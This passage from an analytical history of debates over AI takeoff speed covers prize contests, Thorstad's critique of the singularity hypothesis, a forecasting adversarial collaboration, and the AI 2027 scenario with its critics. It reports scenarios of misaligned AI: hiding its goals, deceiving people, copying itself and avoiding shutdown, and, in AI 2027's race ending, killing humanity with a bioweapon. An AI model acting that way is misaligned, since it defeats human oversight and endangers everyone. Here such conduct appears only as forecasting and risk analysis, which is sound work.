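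In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued for a forecast in which a small team builds a compact program that rewrites itself and overtakes the world within days or weeks, with hardly any warning. This forecast lost ground, mainly among people who worked on AI safety or funded it. Several readers of Christiano's essay said at the time that it had moved them towards expecting a gradual takeoff, and more than one singled out his treatment of chimpanzees. Another moved the other way, because he had expected a better argument from someone so able. A later reviewer on LessWrong judged that the essay had significantly shifted many people's opinions. This evidence is anecdotal, but Open Philanthropy's choices fit it, since AI speeds up research gradually in the model it published in 2023.

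Even around MIRI, the expected timescale had lengthened. In 2018 one commenter summed up the institute's position as believing that general AI would destroy or save the world within five years of its invention. He thought the disagreement with Christiano was less about months or years than about whether something nearly as capable would come first. Yudkowsky did not change his view, and said his own mistake had been to take a position too close to Hanson's.

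Walsh and Chollet had little visible influence on the change. They had argued against the intelligence explosion itself, and few advocates stopped believing in it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander presented Christiano as Hanson's successor and reported that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI would double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. As Alexander noted in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a "slow" takeoff can be very fast. Davidson gave even odds that AI would go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it in less than three years.

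## 2021 to 2024: Prizes for counter-arguments and a structured test of disagreement

By 2021 effective altruists were spending large sums on AI risk, guided partly by their estimates of when powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy had asked outside experts to review its long reports on these questions and published the reviews. In 2022 a newer funder offered to pay anyone who could change its mind about them.

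### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had commented on Karnofsky's critique ten years earlier. In September 2022 Beckstead announced prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed or informed the fund's views on AI. He thought others had not examined those views closely enough, and he said it was possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow".

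The announcement gave the fund's current probabilities, which were Beckstead's own, so entrants knew which estimates they had to change. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Current probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people lose control of it and humanity dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
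| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

These thresholds slightly favoured sceptics over people who thought the fund too relaxed. Moving someone from 15% to 3% takes evidence that favours the sceptical side by about six to one, while moving them from 15% to 75% takes evidence of seventeen to one the other way. None of the three claims was about an intelligence explosion, so an entrant who proved that software improvements get harder too quickly for one to happen would have won one of the large prizes only if the proof also changed one of these probabilities.

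The fund also offered consolation prizes, including $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if it moved nobody past a threshold. Beckstead named Hanson's and Karnofsky's earlier work among the pieces that might have qualified. The fund would judge the entries itself, without explanations or appeals. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake, so he arranged for a second panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting short-term events. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused a large prize, the fund would pay at least $200,000 to one such entrant for each claim.

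Readers found weaknesses in the design within days. The fund did not promise to read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to identify the ones that deserved attention. One commenter pointed out that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had received almost no votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the judges might have missed them if they had not read every entry. Another noted that the rules seemed to exclude the argument that AI risk was real but money could do little about it.

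The most detailed objection concerned the reviews that Open Philanthropy had already published. Two of the economists who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive economic growth had rejected its main conclusion. Ben Jones thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely, and Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth at "Like 0% low", because he expected limits on output and demand to hold growth back. Karnofsky had nevertheless written that he held his view more strongly after the reviews. The commenter asked why experts should spend weeks on an essay when earlier criticism had changed so little.

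Davidson replied that the reviews were more favourable overall than the quotations suggested, and that his responses to the two economists explained why he still disagreed with them. Greg Colbourn, a reader who thought the fund's probabilities were too low, added that Jones had appealed to his own intuitions and admitted he might be wrong, and that Vollrath had granted that AI could create new products people would want. Colbourn had a point, since an intuition is hard for an author to answer, but potential entrants still had no example of a review that had changed the funders' minds.

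The serious entries listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page include an essay by Katja Grace, who ran a research group on AI forecasting and was herself concerned about the risk. She looked for gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe and observed that much of it would also imply that large companies had already destroyed everyone. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that long-range planning is less useful in an unpredictable world than people suppose, so an AI that planned further ahead than people would not automatically defeat people with good short-term AI tools.

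FTX went bankrupt that November, about six weeks before the deadline, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. The superforecasters never got the chance to overrule the fund, so it is unknown whether the fund would have paid $1.5 million for an argument that it was wrong.

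### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2022) soon announced a smaller contest of its own with different judges, saying it did not want the entrants' work to go to waste. Essays published for the earlier prize were eligible.

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays that addressed either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The rules set no thresholds this time because the judges disagreed with one another. They put the first probability anywhere from about 10% to 45%, and the second from about 5% to 50%. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the other third on how well it clarified the concepts. The judges were anonymous employees from both the global health team and the team that worked on the long-term future, and they promised to consider every entry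 made in good faith.

The contest drew 135 entries. According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges chose these:

| Prize | Winner | Argument in brief |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates show that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | The sudden rise of humans is no evidence that AI's abilities will jump |
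| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Training is very unlikely to produce an AI that hides its real goals |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | An AI trained only to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Uncertainty about each step towards disaster makes a low risk more likely than the average estimate implies |

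Pope's essay was the most relevant to the intelligence explosion, because it challenged the lesson that Yudkowsky had drawn from humans and chimpanzees. Pope argued that humans gained power suddenly because they began to pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, after millions of years in which almost everything an animal learned died with it. AI developers have no similar untapped source of knowledge, he argued, because they already train each system on what others have learned. Hanson had given culture a similar role in 2008. A critic named Max H objected that the real worry was AI at or above the human level, which might gain a decisive advantage from a few insights about deceiving people, however smoothly it had reached that level. Pope answered that in the second half of his essay he had considered how more advanced AI might improve suddenly, and had judged those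 cases manageable.

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow started from the standard economic result that people who expect to be much richer soon, or to be dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In the simplest version, each percentage point of expected annual growth or annual risk of death adds about one point to the interest rate after inflation. Investors who expected growth of 30% a year would therefore demand rates far above any on offer. The three concluded that either the markets were wrong or transformative AI was not close.

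The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal, was puzzled that the judges rated the essay so highly. Several readers thought it obvious that most investors had never considered AGI, in which case their silence is weak evidence about whether it is coming. The forecaster Matthew Barnett added that rates might fall if people rushed to invest for fear of missing out on vast wealth. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest himself, replied that investors had a strong financial incentive to be right and that their opinion counted for something. It did, but the essay is better evidence about investors' beliefs than about the future of AI.

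When someone asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft said he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He explained that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their position, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. According to the announcement, the judges found some of the winners' arguments much more convincing than others, but it did not specify which. Mowshowitz complained that outsiders could not tell which points had been useful, and that most of the effort would probably be wasted.

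Open Philanthropy paid its opponents, and the best of them quite well. It also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI, and it had already recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's later work. This funding is a stronger sign of interest in criticism than a list of objections with answers. But the judges never published their probabilities before and after reading the essays, so there is no way to check whether the essays changed their views even slightly.

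In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked readers to refute his belief that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had long overestimated how far away AI was and underestimated its danger. He cited a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away, and an analysis by Joseph Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. He said that invitations for dissenters to give talks would not impress him, and asked whether anyone with a more alarming view had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared.

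The replies refuted part of this. In 2017 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had expected AGI in about 15 years, and the median date given by eight participants in an exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute that year was 2034. One respondent thought that people close to Open Philanthropy had also generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. None of this shows who controlled the grants, but Yudkowsky's distinction is useful and applies equally to sceptics. A funder can publish critics and even give them prizes without letting their criticism affect its grants.

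### Cremer and Kemp

Some critics described a much colder reception. Carla Zoe Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of a similar centre in Cambridge, both worked in the field they were criticising. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing ways of studying threats to humanity were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They wanted clearer definitions, better methods of assessing risk and more room for different values. In the book chapter version, they described the dominant approach as "techno-utopian" and said that it did not represent what most people value. They also called it undemocratic, because it suited elites who were adding to the risk.

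Cremer and Kemp released the paper in December 2021 with an account of how it had come about. They said some colleagues had tried to stop publication, mostly for fear of offending the field's funders, and that they had lost friends and collaborators over the dispute. They also said other effective altruists had read the drafts carefully and disagreed politely. A later commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that early readers had told the pair the paper was both too broad and too narrow, and both too harsh and not direct enough.

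Cremer and Kemp did not name the people who had pressed them, so outsiders could not check their account or hear the other side. A colleague who advises against publishing a paper may think it is bad or be worried about a grant, and could easily have both reasons. But the fear Cremer and Kemp described did not require a threat from a funder, because when a handful of donors support most of a field, researchers can work out for themselves whom it would be unwise to annoy. The chance of winning a $50,000 prize does little to reassure an employee who fears for their career.

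Cremer then proposed that effective altruists make decisions more democratically and with less power at the centre. One reply was that the community does not own its donors' money. That is true, but anyone who makes this reply concedes her point about where the power lay.

The paper was about method and values, and its claims did not depend on whether machines can improve themselves. The most thorough criticism of the intelligence explosion itself came from another institution that effective altruists supported, and its author reported no such trouble.

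### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

David Thorstad wrote *Against the singularity hypothesis* at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which released it as a working paper in 2022. *Philosophical Studies* published it in 2024. Earlier sceptics had usually argued that general intelligence is a confused idea or that human-level AI is a long way off. Thorstad conceded both points to the advocates for the sake of argument and questioned only how fast intelligence would grow after AI reached human level.

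His definition has three parts: the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents grows, it grows at an accelerating rate, and it continues to do so until a fundamental break in human history, when machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person take control of what happens next.

The second part is more demanding than it sounds. At a steady 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates had in mind faster, hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

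Thorstad stressed that an intelligence explosion requires such growth to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Past acceleration is therefore weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating across several more orders of magnitude.

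He gave five reasons for doubt. The first was that a claim this unusual starts with a low probability, so its supporters need to give strong evidence for it, not just show that nothing in physics forbids it.

The second is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad added that replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't help much, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

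Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If a program spends one-tenth of its time on a step that engineers can't speed up, they can't make the whole program more than ten times faster, however much they improve the rest. Self-improving AI would also depend on mines, factories and power stations, and he did not believe that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

The fourth is physical limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power runs through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

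His fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, or nearly 25 doublings. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and Thorstad doubted that many people would say they had. He cited a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each case computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved roughly linearly.

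Thorstad then examined the two best-known philosophical defences. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objected that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also noted that Chalmers had treated intelligence as if it were the same as skill at design, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not invent the computer.

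Bostrom had offered more detail. He divided the effort that goes into improving an AI, which he called optimisation power, by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's own intelligence, the result depends on recalcitrance:

| Effort needed for one more unit of intelligence | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | A straight line |
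| Stays the same | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | Hyperbolic |

Thorstad examined Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He found some plausible but modest. Developers could tidy up the first software copy of a brain, give an AI a larger library to read or buy it more hardware, but none of these steps obviously leads to superintelligence. He found that other reasons, such as the idea that one clever insight might be enough, restated the hope without evidence.

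Bostrom's remaining argument was an appeal to history. He had asked readers to suppose that systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort behind them stayed roughly constant, which would mean recalcitrance had been falling. Thorstad replied that the effort had not been constant, since it had risen eighteenfold for chips, and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence. He concluded that the historical evidence instead pointed to rising recalcitrance.

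This reply's argument about effort is weaker than it looks. Research effort per doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so a doubling at the end of the period added millions of times more transistors than one at the start. The effort needed for each additional transistor, which is how Bostrom measured recalcitrance, therefore fell enormously. In the earlier growth model, research input doubled about four times while its results doubled about 21 times, which makes r roughly 5. So in Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find, they did not get harder nearly fast enough to have prevented acceleration if machines had been able to do the research.

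So Thorstad's case depends heavily on his fifth reason, which depends on the choice of scale. On the usual chess rating scale, for example, every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line means odds that rise exponentially. Nobody knows which kind of scale suits the ability to do AI research. Thorstad could fairly answer that it is up to the advocates to resolve this, since he had asked them to specify a measure of intelligence on which their predicted growth makes sense, and then to show that more intelligence on that measure brings the powers they expect.

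Thorstad's bottleneck argument is limited in a different way, because a tenfold ceiling rules out machines that improve a millionfold in a week but would still allow ten years of AI progress in one year. His definition excludes an explosion that modest, and he said explicitly that weaker economic claims deserved separate consideration. He therefore refuted, or at least seriously damaged, the version that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had defended, but not the "slow" takeoff that Christiano and Davidson had already proposed in its place.

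He commended some people for building cases for AI risk that do not depend on an intelligence explosion, but argued that they had more work to do. If AI advances slowly, rivals have time to catch up with the leader and people have time to react, which makes it harder to show that one system could take control. Safety research done today may also be obsolete by the time it is needed, as Karnofsky had warned in 2012.

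### How advocates answered Thorstad

Much of the public response appeared under Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first commenter, who admitted to having read only the summary, accused Thorstad of confusing a fast takeoff with a slower one that still accelerates. The commenter cited work by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which growth becomes hyperbolic, as it does in the earlier growth model when r is above 1, even though ideas get steadily harder to find. Their result requires AI to replace most workers and the economy to turn its income into more AI.

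A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive. The defender said they were one of Thorstad's five reasons for demanding a strong argument from the other side, and that Thorstad had found the leading arguments too weak. This reply describes the paper accurately, but it does not show that the economic argument is also too weak.

Another reader called bottlenecks a poor objection because AI developers can substitute one input for another. They can use computing power to make more data if it runs short, or build larger systems if better algorithms are slow to arrive. This works only as long as every input has a substitute, an assumption Davidson and Houlden later flagged in their own model. A third reader argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures capable of designing something smarter, since they began to do it almost as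 soon as they could, and asked what evidence Thorstad would accept short of the explosion itself. Thorstad had partly answered this by asking for a measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, but he had not said how long the growth would have to continue to convince him.

Neither side argued well about economics. The paper's defender told the first commenter to hire people with doctorates in the subject, publish in leading journals, and otherwise defer to the existing literature, which was sceptical. This resembled advocates telling critics to "read the Sequences". An advocate said he had advised colleagues against taking the case for explosive growth to academic economists. He expected most economists to reject the premise as crazy, and he doubted that they could teach much to people who had already thought about it. Yudkowsky had said much the same about Horvitz's panel in 2009.

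Academic philosophers have since returned to the subject. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts much of the recent criticism. It treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety. A similar forecast would remain if Thorstad is right about orders of magnitude and his critics are right about the next few doublings.

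### Twenty-two people try to find what would change their minds

In the 2022 tournament that earned it $75,000, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the likelihood of various dangers to humanity and then to try to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Months of argument did little to close the gap, and it was unclear why.

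The Forecasting Research Institute therefore set up an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their views. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 participants, of whom eleven were specialists worried about AI and eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. They considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered.

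For about eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, questioned experts and argued with one another. Most spent dozens of hours on it. They also summarised the other side's case well enough to suggest that they had understood it. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe had fallen from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's estimate more than a hundred times as high as the sceptics'.

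The more original part of the study was a search for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. Participants gave their probability of catastrophe and then said what it would be if a particular event did or did not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the method with an imaginary forecaster, Eve, who puts the risk at 3%. She sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate would stay at 3% whether or not it happened, so the question is useless as a crux for her. The question would be useful if such an attack would raise her estimate to 10%.

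One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, so such a finding would worry them. If testers found no such ability, the worried group would be reassured, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Even so, the question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Most of the other good questions mattered to only one side. The worried group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies spread and whether AI systems tried to gain power.

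The two groups were closer on some questions than on the headline one. Both put the chance at about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups thus differed by about four centuries on how long machines would take to become the main force after surpassing people. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same interval in 2008, though by much less.

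This helps explain why so much discussion changed people's views so little. The participants already knew the main arguments, so hearing them again gave them little reason to change. They mainly disagreed about the decades or centuries after AI reaches the human level, and hardly anything that could happen by 2030 bears directly on that. They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Like Thorstad, the sceptics started from how rarely the world changes suddenly, and they asked for strong evidence of an exception. The worried group presumed that creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous, and wanted evidence that it would be safe. Someone who starts with a 0.1% estimate of the risk can find an argument quite good, double the estimate and still be at 0.2%.

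The sample was tiny, and the institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence of how less committed people would respond. Rosenberg (2025) published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

Both the superforecasters and the specialists in the 2022 tournament underestimated some advances in AI. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI. But when the institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened, it found that the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

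## 2025 to August 2026: AI 2027, its bets and its critics

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed mainly about what would follow human-level AI, and few events before 2030 could settle that. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast that events could contradict much sooner. It is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, with appendices that give numerical forecasts and the reasons for them.

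Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander presented the scenario as the sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Alexander thought had turned out to be a basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks.

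### How the scenario works

Lifland described the AI 2027 scenario in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the scenario, by early 2026, AI makes software progress at the leading American company 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027 the company has almost fully automated its programming, and China steals its best model. The automated programmers then set off recursive self-improvement, which leads from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year.

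By then the AI has goals its makers did not intend, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control of its AI. Lifland said he and his colleagues had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem within months, but could not make the politics believable.

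AI 2027 makes two separate claims. The first is about when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. AI 2027 bases this estimate mainly on the research group METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The second claim is that superintelligence will follow within months or a year, because the gains from faster research will outweigh the growing difficulty of each improvement. This is the old question of whether r is above 1, about which Lifland said he was very uncertain.

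AI 2027 took its title from the year its authors thought most likely, not from their median, the year by which they gave an event an even chance. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 when they started writing and 2028 when they published. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone was 2030. A footnote on the front page explained this, but many readers took the title as a prediction, and Lifland told AXRP that people had focused on the date more than he expected.

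### Reviewers, bets and a list of replies

*AI 2027* said that hundreds of people had reviewed it before publication, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A critic later remarked that some of them had seen only bits of it. Lifland and his colleagues answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that Gary Marcus had reported reading "a little piece of it in draft", but that they had sent him the full website. They did offer the whole draft to Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics in the field, but he had not tested most of it, so his name on a list of reviewers would be little evidence of its quality.

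AI 2027 also published a disagreement among its contributors. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline appendix, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters did. Its forecast appeared in the same graph as theirs.

After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet, and it announced the first two wagers in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time made this roughly a fair bet, while Lifland's implied that the project was more likely to lose. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. In April 2028 he will either win $100 or lose $800, so the bet made sense for him only if he was at least 89% sure of winning. The possible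 judges include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time.

Most of the other offers were in effect bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and the project did not want to make the same bet repeatedly. It asked for conditional bets on what would happen if an explosion occurred. Unlike earlier bets in this dispute, these would test the mechanism as well as the date.

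The same post collected objections and replied to them. The most important came from the software engineer Steve Newman, who noted that AI 2027 itself estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at the ordinary pace. To fit that into a year or so, AI would have to speed up every part of the work enormously, and Newman thought at least one bottleneck of the kind Thorstad had described would probably prevent this.

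The project endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He pointed out that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything they do, no part of the job still requires people. The computing power needed for experiments could still be a bottleneck, and he agreed it might be a very important one. But he thought that better judgement about which experiments to run could get much more out of the same computers. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times more effectively than the typical one. If equal gains in skill keep bringing tenfold improvements beyond the human range, an AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would use computing power 100 times more effectively than that employee.

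Greenblatt identified the right question but answered it by extending a guess about people to minds far outside the human range. Lifland later told AXRP that a fast intelligence explosion would probably depend on this kind of judgement, which he called research taste. The speed at which AI gains it is the most important number in that part of the forecast, and he said nobody had publicly studied it.

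Several of the project's other replies assumed a fast explosion. Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, objected that it had one company well ahead instead of a crowd of close competitors. The AI Futures Project answered that in an explosion even a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability. Anton Leicht argued that investors would stop paying for ever larger projects unless AI companies sold useful products widely. The project replied that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for a year, and that a year would be enough. Neither answer would persuade someone who agreed with Newman about bottlenecks.

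The replies about outside shocks were stronger. Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15% to 17%. The computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year, so developers would make up a 17% loss in about six weeks. A writer called Yitzi imagined a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delaying the explosion into the next decade. The project agreed this was possible. If three such shocks each have a 30% chance, a story about the most likely future would leave out each one, but there is a 66% chance of at least one happening. This is partly why the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027.

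### The accelerating curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique nearly as long as the appendix it criticised. The physicist had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, but changed their mind as it kept spreading. They examined only the timeline model, including its code.

In the simpler of the model's two versions, AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability in early 2025, and this time horizon would double in the next 4.5 months. Lifland and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic gave substantial weight both to a curve on which every doubling took the same time and to one they called superexponential, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

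With that second curve, the first n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n becomes, the total never reaches 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, even without any help from AI in the research:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months, if each takes 4.5 months |
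|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | About 6 working weeks | 29 | 45 |
| 16 | About 8 working years | 37 | 72 |
| 30 | Over 100,000 working years | 43 | 135 |

The forecasters disagreed widely about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's figure was a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years. This difference would separate their dates by more than two years on the steady curve but by seven or eight months on the accelerating one, because the doublings come so quickly by then.

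The starting point matters even less. Peter Johnson, another critic who had examined the code, changed the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. He joked that the model would get from "a sloth with an abacus" to general AI within a few years. When the curve reaches infinity depends only on the length of the first doubling and how quickly the doublings shorten. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15% it would do so after 30. Yet the first version of the model used 10% in every accelerating run, with no allowance for uncertainty.

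The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting point should change the other assumptions too. They thought doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI would start with much slower doublings, and the whole curve would shift later. This is a good answer to the joke about the sloth, but it gives no evidence for 10%.

titotal also showed how little the data could help. METR had measured only 11 AI systems, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the measurements closely. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. With other plausible assumptions, titotal drew six curves on which superhuman coders arrived in less than a year, in ten years or never.

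Another reader who had looked at the code described a similar reaction in *The practical value of flawed models*. That reader had distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero but missed many of the problems titotal found.

### What Lifland accepted

titotal sent the draft to Lifland, who checked it for factual errors. He disagreed with its general view of forecasting but accepted some of its criticisms and promised changes. titotal in turn withdrew a claim that the appendix had left out one of its own estimates, after the authors showed them where it was.

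The most consequential fault was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. The model started with a speed-up of 1.1, meaning research went 10% faster than without AI, and in Lifland's version it reached 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. titotal ran the model backwards and found a speed-up of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole figure, so the speed-up halfway through a run was 3.06 instead of 1.87. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, correcting this alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

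titotal found problems with the second, more complicated version too. Its description began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The authors had assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, well above the 1.5 they expected from the best human. Had they chosen a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the human level. In any case the simulation did not use the fitted curve, because each forecaster had entered a date by judgement. Lifland and his colleagues defended the use of judgement but agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, blamed a lack of time and removed it from their next model.

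They also apologised for a widely shared graph that showed an accelerating curve running through METR's measurements. The curve was a rough illustration that had not come from their model, and they later found an error in the code that drew it. Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new measurements close to the curve as modest support for the forecast. The team pointed out that the curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path to the scenario's date, so comparing new results with it had made their case look weaker than it was. They were right about the comparison, but readers had no way of knowing that the curve did not come from the model.

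Kokotajlo and Lifland first replied to titotal in June, saying that the criticisms were not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. They later added a note saying that a significant move was plausible after all. By December they had added up the effects of all the corrections from titotal and Johnson, along with a few small ones of their own. In the simpler model, with Lifland's estimates, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty scheme for useful criticism.

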